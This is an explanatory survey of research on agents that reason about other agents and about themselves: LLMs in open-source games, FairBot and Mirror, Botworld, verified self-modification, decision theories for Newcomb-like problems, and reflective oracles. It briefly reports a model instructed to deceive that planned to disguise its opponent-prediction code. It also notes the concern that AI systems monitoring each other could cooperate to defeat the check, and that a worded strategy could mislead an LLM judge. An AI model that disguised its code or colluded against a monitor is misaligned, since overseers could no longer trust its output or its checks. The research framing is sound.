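Language models can predict what a program will do without running it or proving anything about it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this on 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% after they replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. The models tested are much weaker than those of late 2026.

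Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write Python programs for two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid and get a point for any coin they collect, but if a player takes a coin of the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points. Over ten rounds of rewriting, each player saw the opponent's previous program before writing its next one. The finished programs could also read the opponent's current code during play.

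The programs used this access most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on variants of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The language model still analyzed its opponent's code, but it did so between rounds and wrote its conclusions into the next program. In one Coin Game, a model told to deceive where useful found that its opponent always followed a simple greedy rule. It wrote a program that used that rule to predict the opponent's next move, and planned to disguise the prediction as a slightly improved greedy method.

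In a separate experiment, researchers instructed DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that compare the opponent's code with their own and cooperate if the two are similar. This is a looser version of CliqueBot, which requires an exact match. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, even though the model had written the two programs in each pair independently. The comparison may not explain the cooperation, because the instructions also suggested starting with cooperation and falling back on tit for tat when the comparison was inconclusive. Two programs that started with cooperation and then played tit for tat would cooperate in every round without reading any code. To isolate the effect of reading code, researchers would have to run the same programs without access to each other's code.

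Neither experiment produced a reported example of FairBot, either proof-based or simulation-based. The models had little reason to invent one, since tit for tat is simpler and works well in a repeated game. A one-shot game would be a better test because programs would have no past moves to react to.

### FairBot in plain English

The closest thing to FairBot in this recent work is Mirror, a strategy written in prose. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaced programs with short documents and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, decide how each strategy would act after reading the other. In each round, one player has a sum of money and either shares it equally or keeps it all. Each of nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself. Mirror shares if and only if the other strategy would share with it.

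Mirror shared with every strategy except the one that always takes everything, and it got the highest total score, 59.055. The runner-up got 59.005, a tiny difference given that receiving a share in a single round was worth 3.43 points. The strategies shared in 55 of the 81 decisions (68%), but they gave up little by doing so, since a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each made the same choice in at least 78 of the 81 decisions, so the results don't depend much on which model acts as judge.

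When Mirror plays a copy of itself, its rule is satisfied if both share or if both take everything. When FairBot plays its own copy, Löb's theorem implies that both cooperate. For Mirror, the language model acting as judge chose sharing, which Glass calls "a disposition of the arena, not a property of any strategy". A different judge could have chosen the other outcome and still followed the rule.

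Outside such games, agents usually know much less about each other than they would from reading a full program or strategy document. They may know only that they are built on the same family of models. Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to programs with such partial information, and in their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information led to more cooperation. The researchers see this partly as a danger, because developers may use one AI system to check another, and two systems that cooperate with each other could defeat the check.

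Running systems have kept FairBot's condition for cooperating, that the opponent would cooperate in return, but not its method of checking that condition. εGroundedFairBot uses a random choice to escape the circularity of two programs each checking the other, and Mirror relies on a language model's judgement, so neither needs Löb's theorem to run. A proof still shows that two copies of εGroundedFairBot cooperate and that defectors don't profit. Mirror has no such guarantee, and a cleverly worded strategy might persuade the language model that it would share when it wouldn't.

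## What was Botworld built to test, and what was run in it?

The programs in these tournaments could read each other's code but couldn't damage or rewrite it. Most theories of ideal agents go further and place the agent outside its environment, connected to it only by an input channel for observations and rewards and an output channel for actions. The environment therefore can't take the agent apart or alter its program. MIRI gives the example of heat that causes errors in a computer's memory. An agent designed around this division, such as AIXI, has no way to understand that heat could interfere with its own reasoning.

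A few theories had already dropped the division between agent and environment. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) defined a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment computes and can modify. Such definitions are abstract, and it is hard to picture what an agent that fits them would do in a concrete situation. MIRI released Botworld, a simulated world by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, in 2014 to provide such situations. On the scale of implementation, it is a test environment.

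### Robots whose programs are part of the world

Botworld is a grid of squares, with walls where squares are missing. Each square can hold several robots and items. A robot has a frame that limits how much it can carry, a processor that limits how many instructions it runs per step, and a set of memory registers. These parts can also lie on the ground as items. *Illiterate Botworld* (Soares, 2014), which contains the code without the technical report's explanations, gives each robot seven commands.

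| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Move | Goes to one of the eight neighbouring squares |
| Lift | Picks up an item, unless another robot reaches for it in the same step |
| Drop | Puts down an item |
| Inspect | Reads the processor and entire memory of another robot on the same square |
| Destroy | Breaks a robot on the same square into parts and wipes its memory |
| Build | Assembles parts on the square into a new robot and loads its memory |
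| Pass | Does nothing |

A robot can reprogram another by destroying it and building a new one from the parts. Shields block both inspection and destruction, but each attempt uses one up, so two robots acting together can get past a single shield.

Register 0 holds a robot's program, register 1 its input and register 2 its output. At each step, the simulation reads every robot's command from register 2 and works out the results. It then writes a description of each robot's square into that robot's register 1 and runs its program for as many instructions as its processor allows. The description includes other robots' frames and belongings but not their memories, so a robot can read another's program only by using a move to inspect it.

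The programming language, constree, has only four instructions, which empty a register, join two pieces of data, split a piece of data in two, or copy one register to another if a third is empty. Even addition has to be built from these. Each instruction disappears from register 0 as it runs, so any program that repeats itself must keep copying instructions back into that register. Robots therefore constantly rewrite their own programs. An invalid instruction erases the robot's whole memory.

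### Complex agents, simple games

After Botworld's release, many people asked what to do with it, and some suggested a programming competition with prizes. Soares replied in *Exploring Botworld* that it was a tool for reasoning about formal theories of agents. Researchers would imagine an agent in an awkward situation, look for where the theory failed, and use Botworld to find the simplest example of the failure. He expected most of this work to "describe complex agents playing simple games", and promised several posts.

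He also added four games, including a single-step prisoner's dilemma. Two robots start on their players' home squares, each holding an item worth $1 to its own player and $2 to the other. Each robot can stay or move to the other's square, and each player scores the value of the items held by robots on their home square at the end. Moving counts as cooperating, and the payoffs are the same as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, but in dollars instead of points.

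The robots start on different squares and can inspect only robots on their own square, so neither can read the other's program before choosing. The game introduces Botworld's rules well but uses none of the features that distinguish Botworld from an ordinary game.

### The Precommitment game

Another of the four games does depend on those features. Soares explained it in *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, one of the promised posts. The player's robot, Rob, starts on its home square with cargo worth $1. The only other square holds a second robot, Omega, with cargo worth $100 and enough shields to protect it. Rob has five steps to bring the valuable cargo home.

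| Step | Rob | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves to Omega's square | Waits |
| 2 | Holds the required program in memory | Inspects Rob |
| 3 | Drops the $1 cargo | Drops the $100 cargo if Rob passed the inspection |
| 4 | Picks up the $100 cargo | Can pick up the $1 cargo |
| 5 | Returns home | |

Omega lacks the computing resources to simulate Rob, so it looks for a fixed arrangement in Rob's first eight registers. One register must contain the command to drop the cargo, and another must contain a short program that sends this command to the output register. Waiting loops before and after that program keep Rob from running any other code until the second loop ends.

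Soares wrote a small robot that wins, and the published code plays it against Omega twice in a row. Soares calls the robot "a hard-coded static strategy" and says we want a program that could learn how Omega works and work out a winning strategy for itself.

His candidate was AIXItl, Hutter's bounded version of AIXI, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. Nobody ran it, because it needs far too much computation, so Soares argued from the rules instead. Suppose AIXItl runs in Rob's memory and uses registers 1 and 2 as its input and output channels. It can put any command in register 2, but it has no control over the other registers, so the arrangement Omega requires will never appear. AIXItl can therefore do no better than keep its own $1, even if it plays the game over and over with unlimited time to learn.

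This argument is sound even without a test run, because it depends only on which registers AIXItl can change. The comparison with the small winning robot is less informative since, as one commenter pointed out, that robot wins because its author knew the rules. A general learner that could rewrite itself would start without that knowledge and would probably break its own program before learning anything useful.

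Connecting AIXItl's output to its program registers would remove the restriction, but Soares replied that the result would no longer be AIXItl. Nothing would guarantee that the program it wrote for the next step could still learn. To get around this, another commenter proposed that the robot save a backup, let AIXItl write a program for the rest of the memory, run that program and then restore the backup. AIXItl would treat each program as an action, and the machine could change its own code without losing AIXItl. Soares thought a variant of AIXItl could probably be made to work, but he preferred to study self-modification with a model designed for it.

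A longer disagreement was about what AIXI could learn about itself. AIXI's hypotheses include worlds that contain a machine behaving almost exactly like AIXI, so it could learn that such a machine exists and predict what would happen if someone damaged the machine. A commenter took this to mean that AIXI could learn the relevant facts about its own body. Soares answered that AIXI would still treat the machine as a separate object, and would plan as if it could go on acting after the machine was destroyed. Wyeth and Hutter analyzed failures of this kind mathematically in 2025.

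Soares also gave an example in which nobody reads any code. Rob and Omega get 2 points each if they cooperate. Rob can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but finding out how takes a long computation that heats Rob's processor. Omega measures the temperature and defects if Rob gets hot, leaving each with 1. AIXItl always does an enormous amount of computation, so it always runs hot and gets 1. One reader suggested that a hot robot could cooperate so consistently that Omega would learn to ignore the temperature, though this wouldn't help against an Omega with a fixed rule.

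There appears to be no report of a Botworld robot that learned or reasoned its way to a solution. The robots that ran followed fixed strategies, while the complex agents were described in arguments but not run.

### Reasoning about Botworld from inside

To plan its own moves in the Precommitment game, Rob would need to predict what happens when robots move, drop things and inspect each other. Botworld's rules take up several hundred lines of Haskell, and Rob would need a version of them in constree. Soares and Fallenstein recognised this difficulty in the technical report and allowed researchers to replace constree with a more convenient language.

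Even with a better language, a complete simulation of Rob's square could never keep up with the real square, because it would have to include Rob running the simulation. Rob also could not simulate a robot with a faster processor in time to act on the result. Rob would have to reason about such robots in general terms, for example by proving that every program of a certain design avoids a certain outcome.

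*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) describes an attempt to build a Botworld robot that does this. The robot has two parts, a suggester and a verifier. The suggester can be as complicated as its designer likes and doesn't have to be trusted. It proposes an action and a new program for the robot, with a proof that they will do at least as well as a default action and program. The verifier is a short, trusted program that checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the robot adopts the suggestion. Otherwise, it uses the default.

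If the new program has the same design, Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the robot trusting its successor. The robot knows that its successor will only take actions that the successor has proved safe, but if both use the same proof system, the robot can't in general conclude that those actions really are safe.

One partial solution gives each successor a slightly weaker proof system. A robot using system 100 can trust proofs in system 99, its successor using system 99 can trust proofs in system 98, and so on. This works, but the robot can replace itself only 100 times.

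### What Fallenstein and Kumar proved

A method called model polymorphism avoids this fixed countdown. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) explain it with an operating system that can install new versions of itself but must never overwrite a certain file. A version is "safe for t updates" if it and all the versions it allows behave safely through t replacements. Before installing a new version, the system requires a proof that, for every number t, an assumption of strength t implies that the new version is safe for t updates.

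A proof system's strength here is the number of strongly inaccessible cardinals, a very large kind of infinite set, that it assumes to exist. Each is bigger than the last, and ordinary set theory can't prove that there are any. A system that assumes one more of them can prove that whatever the next weaker system proves is true. Moving from "there is a proof that the new version is safe" to "the new version is safe" therefore uses up one level of strength.

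Installing a version also uses up one update, so if the current version has to be safe for five updates, its successor has to be safe for only four. An assumption of strength five is enough to trust the successor's proof, which uses strength four. The same reasoning works for any other number, so the current version meets the standard it sets for its successor, and the successor can set that standard again. But whoever verifies the first version has to accept assumptions of every strength. A single, stronger axiom of set theory covers them all.

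Fallenstein and Kumar implemented this reasoning in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic. They used an existing description of the logic inside itself, and wrote about 1,800 lines of code to connect statements in the inner copy with their counterparts outside. Given a safety property, their code automatically produces a theorem that allows the step from provability to truth, under the assumptions above. This part of the project ran, but they left a system that modifies itself to future work.

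According to MIRI, the reason for this work was that Fallenstein thought studying only the mathematics could mislead researchers about where the engineering difficulties would be. The project bore this out, because the worst difficulty came from a feature of HOL that earlier theoretical work had given no reason to worry about. HOL lets one definition apply to many types of object, and the inner copy had to reproduce that correctly.

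### Where the robot project stopped

A $36,750 grant from the Future of Life Institute, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, funded work on toy agents that reason about their own modifications. By early 2017 the two researchers had described Botworld in HOL and designed the suggester and verifier. Their robots ran programs written in CakeML instead of constree. CakeML's developers had proved its compiler correct. The researchers had only partly finished the proof that the verifier worked.

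Two obstacles remained. The verifier had to run any suggester it received, but CakeML had no proved method for running new code at runtime, so the researchers pasted the suggester's text into the robot's program in advance. The second was a larger form of the problem with constree. A suggester's proof had to contain a description of Botworld, a definition of a good outcome, and all the machinery of model polymorphism, all written in the inner copy of the logic. Doubling the number of definitions more than doubled the time the researchers' software took.

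Kumar and Fallenstein write that they had proposed to build a robot that turns itself into a provably safe robot of the same design, but the project became an attempt to find out how far theorem-proving software was from making that possible. Kumar estimated that the work would take another four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the tools it relied on. Creighton (2019) reports in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* that Kumar later called the proof a massive undertaking. The team did not produce a prototype, but it had built much of the infrastructure and had a better idea of what a prototype would take.

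Nobody appears to have gone back to finish the robot, but the estimate is probably out of date. CakeML can now run new code with proved guarantees, and its developers have used it to compile Candle, a theorem prover with a correctness proof that extends to its machine code. Large proofs also take much less work with AI agents, as they did for Duclaux and colleagues.

Self-replacement is easier when the new version doesn't need to prove anything new. Fallenstein and Kumar mention Milawa, a theorem prover that can replace its entire proof checker. It first requires a proof that the old checker could also have proved everything the new one accepts. The new checker can be much faster, and anyone who trusted the old one has no further reason for doubt. An open-source project has since used CakeML and Candle to prove that a running theorem prover can safely swap its core in a similar way. These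 programs check mathematics and don't have to predict a world around them, which spares them the description of Botworld that made the robot's proofs so long. (Other self-rewriting programs test their changes and do without proofs.)

### Other worlds for embedded agents

Core War, a programming game from the 1980s, is simpler than Botworld and has attracted far more players. Programs share one block of memory, with one instruction in each slot, and try to make each other crash by overwriting any of these instructions. A short loop can damage a large part of the memory quickly, so studying an opponent's code rarely helps. A Botworld robot can reach only its own square and the items on it, which leaves more time for analysis.

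DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, from 2017, are small grids for testing learning agents. In one, an agent that drinks whisky on the way to its goal then moves mostly at random, so its choices affect its later behavior. DeepMind tested two standard reinforcement learning agents in these grids. The agents' learning programs ran outside the grid, where nothing in the game could inspect or rewrite them. The whisky changes one setting from outside the program, but the agent and environment otherwise remain separate.

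| Environment | What can change an agent's program | What has run in it |
|---|---|---|
| Botworld in Haskell | The robot itself, or another robot that destroys and rebuilds it | Robots with fixed strategies, including Soares's winner in the Precommitment game |
| Botworld in HOL | The robot, after checking a proof | Parts of Kumar and Fallenstein's design, but no complete self-modifying robot |
| Core War | Any program that writes to the shared memory | Competing programs, mostly by hobbyists |
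| AI Safety Gridworlds | Nothing, apart from the effect of the whisky | DeepMind's tests of two reinforcement learning agents |

A later proposal would have combined Core War's simple rules with the dilemmas that interest agent foundations researchers. Its author considered Botworld useful but too complex. Programs would run in shared memory and collect dollars, and the same program would have to handle a prisoner's dilemma, a choice between five and ten dollars, and a problem with a reliable predictor. Entrants could practise on public worlds but would be scored on private ones. A program that scored well there would have succeeded on inputs its author did not prepare, which is the condition for a working prototype that no Botworld robot met.

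The predictor was the hardest part to design. It has to run a copy of the agent without looping forever or letting the copy affect the real world, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the predictor. The proposal considers protected areas of memory and extra turns for the predictor, then suggests that the predictor might have to sit outside the world after all. The proposal remained a sketch, and there were no agents to test.

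## Can the decision theories proposed for Newcomb-like problems be built into agents?

The reliable predictor in that proposal comes from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent facing two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in box B only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has already left when the agent chooses whether to take both boxes or only box B.

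Philosophers disagree about what to do. Evidential decision theory recommends the action you would be happiest to learn you had taken. It favors taking only box B, because people who do so get $990,000 on average, while people who take both boxes get $11,000. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. It favors taking both boxes, because the agent's choice cannot change what is in box B, and taking box A as well always adds $1,000. The dispute continues, with new analyses such as *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026).

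Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and recommends the output that would lead to the best outcome. A reliable predictor in Newcomb's problem must have an accurate model of how the agent decides, so the agent and the model are like two calculators on opposite sides of the world working out the same sum. If the agent's function outputs "one box", the prediction almost certainly matches, so the theory recommends taking one box. It differs from evidential decision theory in the smoking lesion problem, set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Evidential decision theory recommends not smoking, because smoking is evidence of having the lesion, while functional decision theory recommends smoking, because the lesion doesn't model anyone's decisions.

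Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, chooses a policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for every possible observation. It picks the policy that looks best before the agent has observed anything, and the agent keeps to it. In the Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if she predicts that he will pay her once they reach town. A traveller who decides afresh in town has no reason to pay, so she leaves him in the desert, but she rescues a traveller whose policy is to pay if rescued. Functional decision theory also recommends paying. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) present choosing between policies as one of two recent insights, the other being logical counterfactuals, for which they say a satisfactory theory does not yet exist.

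### Drawing the links by hand

A program that follows functional decision theory in Newcomb's problem needs only a few lines of code once someone has drawn a diagram of what depends on what. One arrow runs from the agent's decision function to its action, and another runs from the function to the prediction. The program sets the function's output to "one box", follows both arrows and calculates an average payoff of $990,000. It then does the same for "two boxes" and gets $11,000. Programs for the other two theories can use the same diagram and differ only in what they vary.

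| Theory | What the program varies | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The action alone | Takes both boxes | Smokes |
| Evidential | What it would believe after learning of the action | Takes one box | Doesn't smoke |
| Functional | The function's output, wherever something computes it | Takes one box | Smokes |

The hard part is knowing whether to draw the arrow to the prediction, and records of past choices don't show this. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, smokers get cancer 99% of the time, just as people who take both boxes find box B empty 99% of the time.

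An experiment could tell Newcomb's problem apart from the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal decision theorist would sign a binding contract, before the prediction, to take only one box, but would refuse a contract to give up smoking. The first contract changes what the predictor sees when she models the agent, but no contract can remove a lesion. Running the experiment requires changing how the agent decides and then watching what the predictor does, which an agent already standing in front of the boxes can't do.

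Access to source code helps only in easy cases. If the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, the diagram clearly needs an arrow from the agent's decision function to the prediction. If the predictor uses a neural network trained on thousands of other people's choices, the network might be computing a rough version of that function, or it might have picked up a correlation with the agent's age. Functional decision theory has no rule for determining which is true, or how much weight to give a rough version.

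A forum question, *algorithmic formalization of fdt*, asks why there is no "FDTbot" that takes a decision problem and returns the theory's answer, as a chess program returns a move. According to one reply, there is none because the problems are nearly always underspecified and there is no language for describing how their parts are connected. The reply adds that the search can be enormous. An agent that can observe six bits has 64 possible observations, so with two actions it has 2^64, or about 18 billion billion, policies to compare. The person who replied could not think of a problem with more than three binary inputs that anyone had answered correctly.

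Programmers can simulate these theories if they supply the links themselves. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) provides code in which functional decision theory competes directly with its rivals, and reports that the theory does well on classical problems from game theory. Such a contest can show which recommendations succeed in a given population, but not that an agent could have worked them out itself.

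### What would happen if the agent chose differently?

An arrow from the function to the prediction represents what the predictor would have done if the function had given a different output. For a deterministic program, that is a logical counterfactual, much like asking what would be true if 3 + 4 were not 7.

This can go wrong even without a predictor, as in the choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent described earlier proves that it would get nothing for taking the ten, so it takes the five. Its conclusion is true, but only because it never takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

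Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. The usual way to value an action is to average the outcomes over the cases where the agent takes it. If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, those cases have probability zero, and the calculation divides zero by zero. A mistaken belief can also persist, because an agent that believes the ten is worthless never takes it and so never finds out that it is worth ten dollars.

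*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a known repair for spurious proofs, which is to make the agent willing to defy a proof about its own action. Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take the ten, and if it finds one, it takes the ten. Suppose the proof system could show that taking the ten leads to nothing. It can also show that taking the ten leads to ten dollars, so it could conclude that the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent would find this proof and take the ten, which would make the conclusion false. A system that proves only true statements therefore can't prove that taking the ten leads to nothing, as long as the agent searches long enough to find any proof that it won't take the ten.

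This stops the agent from fooling itself about a ten-dollar bill, but it doesn't define what would have happened in harder cases, such as a predictor with an imperfect model. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, discusses one approach based on diagrams with arrows and another based on searching for proofs. Someone still has to decide where the arrows in the diagrams go. Proof search is the basis of the one version of updateless decision theory that a computer can evaluate exactly.

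### Modal UDT

That version, modal UDT, goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it looks for an action that it can prove leads to that outcome, and it takes the first one it finds. If it finds none for any outcome, it takes a default action chosen in advance.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem always correctly predicts what the agent's program will do. Modal UDT first searches for a proof that some action leads to $1,001,000 and finds none. It then searches for a proof for $1,000,000, finds that taking one box leads to it, and takes one box. In the five-and-ten problem, it takes the ten. A spurious proof can't mislead it here, because it never rejects an action because of a proof about that action. When it proves that an action leads to an outcome and acts on that proof, it takes that action. This makes the "if" part of the proven statement true,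 so the outcome must follow.

When both the agent and the problem are formulas of provability logic, a computer can evaluate them as it does modal agents. One reply to the question about an FDTbot points to a Haskell program that does this. Its programmers soon used it on a problem in which a predictor fills box B only if she can prove in Peano Arithmetic that the agent will take one box. They had already worked out on a whiteboard what modal UDT would do, but the program gave a different answer, and they found a mistake in their proof. In this problem, modal UDT takes its default action, whatever that is.

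Box B is empty whichever default the programmer chooses. To prove that the agent will take one box, the predictor would have to prove that the agent's search for a way to get $1,001,000 fails. Peano Arithmetic can't prove this, for much the same reason that PrudentBot needs a stronger system to check how FairBot treats DefectBot. A program that always took one box without any search would get $1,000,000.

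Modal UDT does best on problems whose outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on what anyone can prove about it. It gets the best available outcome in every such problem that provability logic can express, if its proof system assumes enough consistency. But a person has to write the formula for the problem, including how the predictor works, so the Haskell program is another evaluator, not an agent. The formulas have no probabilities, so they can't directly describe a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The full definition also needs a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine that can settle questions no real computer can, although bounded variants exist.

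### What ordinary learning algorithms do

If an agent could learn from experience which choices lead to high reward, nobody would need to write down the links. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied what happens when standard learning algorithms try to do this. Their agents estimate the reward for each action, usually choose the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes try the others. The environment responds both to the action the agent takes and to its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each action.

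In one version of Newcomb's problem, box A is worth 5 and box B is worth 10 when full. The chance that box B is full equals the agent's probability of taking only box B.

| Probability of taking one box | Average reward when it takes one | Average reward when it takes both | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

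The best policy is to always take one box. But whether box B is full or empty, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking only B. An agent that usually takes one box learns this when it experiments, and starts taking both more often. The predictor then fills box B less often, and the agent's average reward falls. The agent's estimates still favor taking both, so it continues until it always takes both and earns 5 instead of 10.

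Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent's policy settles down, its estimates become accurate and it eventually almost always picks the action with the highest estimate, then its final policy must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if every action the agent takes under it is the best one available, given that the agent has that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. An agent that stops experimenting early could keep taking only one box, but only because it never learns what taking both would pay.

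Some agents never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts which of two cities a person will be in and goes there. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with equal probability. A common type of agent gives nearly all its probability to the action that currently looks best, so it can't stay at 50%. As soon as it favors one city, Death becomes more likely to go there, and the other city starts to look better. Softmax agents, another common type, choose better-looking actions more often and become less random over time. In simulations of a version where the best policy is to go to one city two thirds of the time, they reliably found this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem and proved that even softmax agents almost never settle on a policy for it.

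The same kind of algorithm can also learn to take one box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that unmodified reinforcement learning agents facing Newcomb's problem learned the action with the highest expected utility. What an agent learns depends largely on how the programmer builds the predictor. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions, the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. An agent that tries taking both boxes then usually finds box B empty, so ordinary learning leads it to take one. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's source code can know its probabilities without knowing how each random choice will turn out.

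Bell and colleagues worry about practical cases such as self-driving cars. If other drivers know that a car always gives way, they will cut in front of it, and tests in which nobody knew the car's habits would not have revealed this. One possible remedy is for the agent to learn the value of whole policies instead of single actions. In the table above, it would then compare 10 with 5 and take one box. Earlier work had shown that such agents converge to the best of the policies they consider, but Bell and colleagues leave open how practical this would be for larger problems.

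In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues took the idea of a predictor further, with environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in situations that never arise. They propose measuring an agent's self-reflection by its average score across many such environments. Their library of environments is open source, so anyone can use it to test a learning agent.

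### An infra-Bayesian agent

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory for agents whose world is too complex for any of their hypotheses to be exactly right. Unlike an ordinary Bayesian agent, which gives every hypothesis a probability, an infra-Bayesian agent can leave some possibilities without probabilities and judge each policy by the worst of them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first implementation of such an agent.

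Each hypothesis in the program consists of a probability distribution, a scale factor and an offset. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the program adds their value to the offset instead of discarding it. This keeps the agent's later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start. A full hypothesis set would be infinite, but the program needs to store only its corners, just as a polygon can be described by its corners.

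In Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one, the agent takes only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%. This is the right threshold for policies, since taking only the opaque box averages 10a dollars at accuracy a, and taking both averages 11 − 10a. But the programmers gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the formula connecting policy to prediction. Aryal and colleagues say there is nothing to learn in this setting. The experiment shows that the agent calculates correctly from what it was given, which the few lines of code described earlier could also do.

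A different experiment tested learning by having an agent choose repeatedly between two slot machines, one paying out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying machine also occasionally deducted 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepared for the worst. When 99% of worlds were risky, its catastrophe rate was 4%, compared with 65% for a Bayesian agent that had started out 99% sure of being safe. A Bayesian agent with the correct starting probability did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution typically lost it 39.6 points compared with the best policy, while a well-informed Bayesian agent lost 0.4.

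On the scale of implementation, this is a bounded version tested on tasks its authors set up. It handles only a small number of hypotheses, and only problems in which one choice doesn't affect the situation the agent faces at the next. Aryal and colleagues say work on problems with several steps has begun.

### Agents that predict agents like themselves

A predictor as complex as the agent brings back the endless regress of programs that simulate each other. Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid this regress in theory. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. For example, a program can query whether a given program's chance of printing "heads" is above 30%. The oracle returns yes if the chance is higher, returns no if it is lower, and may answer at random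 if it is exactly 30%.

Random answers make this possible. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own chance of printing "heads" is above 50%, then prints "tails" if the answer is yes and "heads" if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program prints "heads" exactly half the time, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case. A fixed-point argument similar to the one behind logical induction's prices shows that an oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

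A player with access to the oracle can work out the opponent's chance of making some move without simulating anyone. It asks whether the chance is above 50%, then above 25% or 75% depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range until, after 20 questions, it knows the chance to within one in a million. It then chooses its best reply. The opponent can do the same, and the oracle's answers are consistent with both.

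The first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to construct one, and it seemed possible that no computer could even approximate their answers. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, showed that a reflective oracle can be limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the oracle's answers. However, nobody can generally know how close the current guess is.

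The "grain of truth" problem, posed by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in 1993, is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies for players who are unsure which strategies in the class they face. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrects and extends the 2016 solution. Its limit-computable oracle handles programs with any finite number of possible output symbols, while the earlier oracle handled programs with two. In a known, repeated game, players using ordinary Bayesian reasoning end up close to a Nash equilibrium, so none can gain much by changing strategy alone. In an unknown game, players can get there by Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting for a while as if it were true.

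These results are proofs about the limit, and nobody appears to have run the construction as an agent. The proofs also assume that all players use the same reflective oracle, but there are many such oracles, and they can disagree about programs that never finish. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see how to justify this assumption for people, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture. Accurate prediction alone also doesn't make copies cooperate, because the only Nash equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma played once is for both players to defect.

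Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use a related oracle for agents that do cooperate with their copies. Their agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. Because it is uncertain which policy it is running, cooperating doesn't contradict anything it knows, and it can calculate what it would expect to see afterward without dividing zero by zero. Like AIXI, it gives more weight to simpler worlds, and a world with two similar agents is simpler than one with two unrelated agents. For example, if describing one agent takes 1,000 bits and specifying that the other is a copy takes 10, the pair needs 1,010 bits, while two unrelated agents need 2,000. The agent therefore treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

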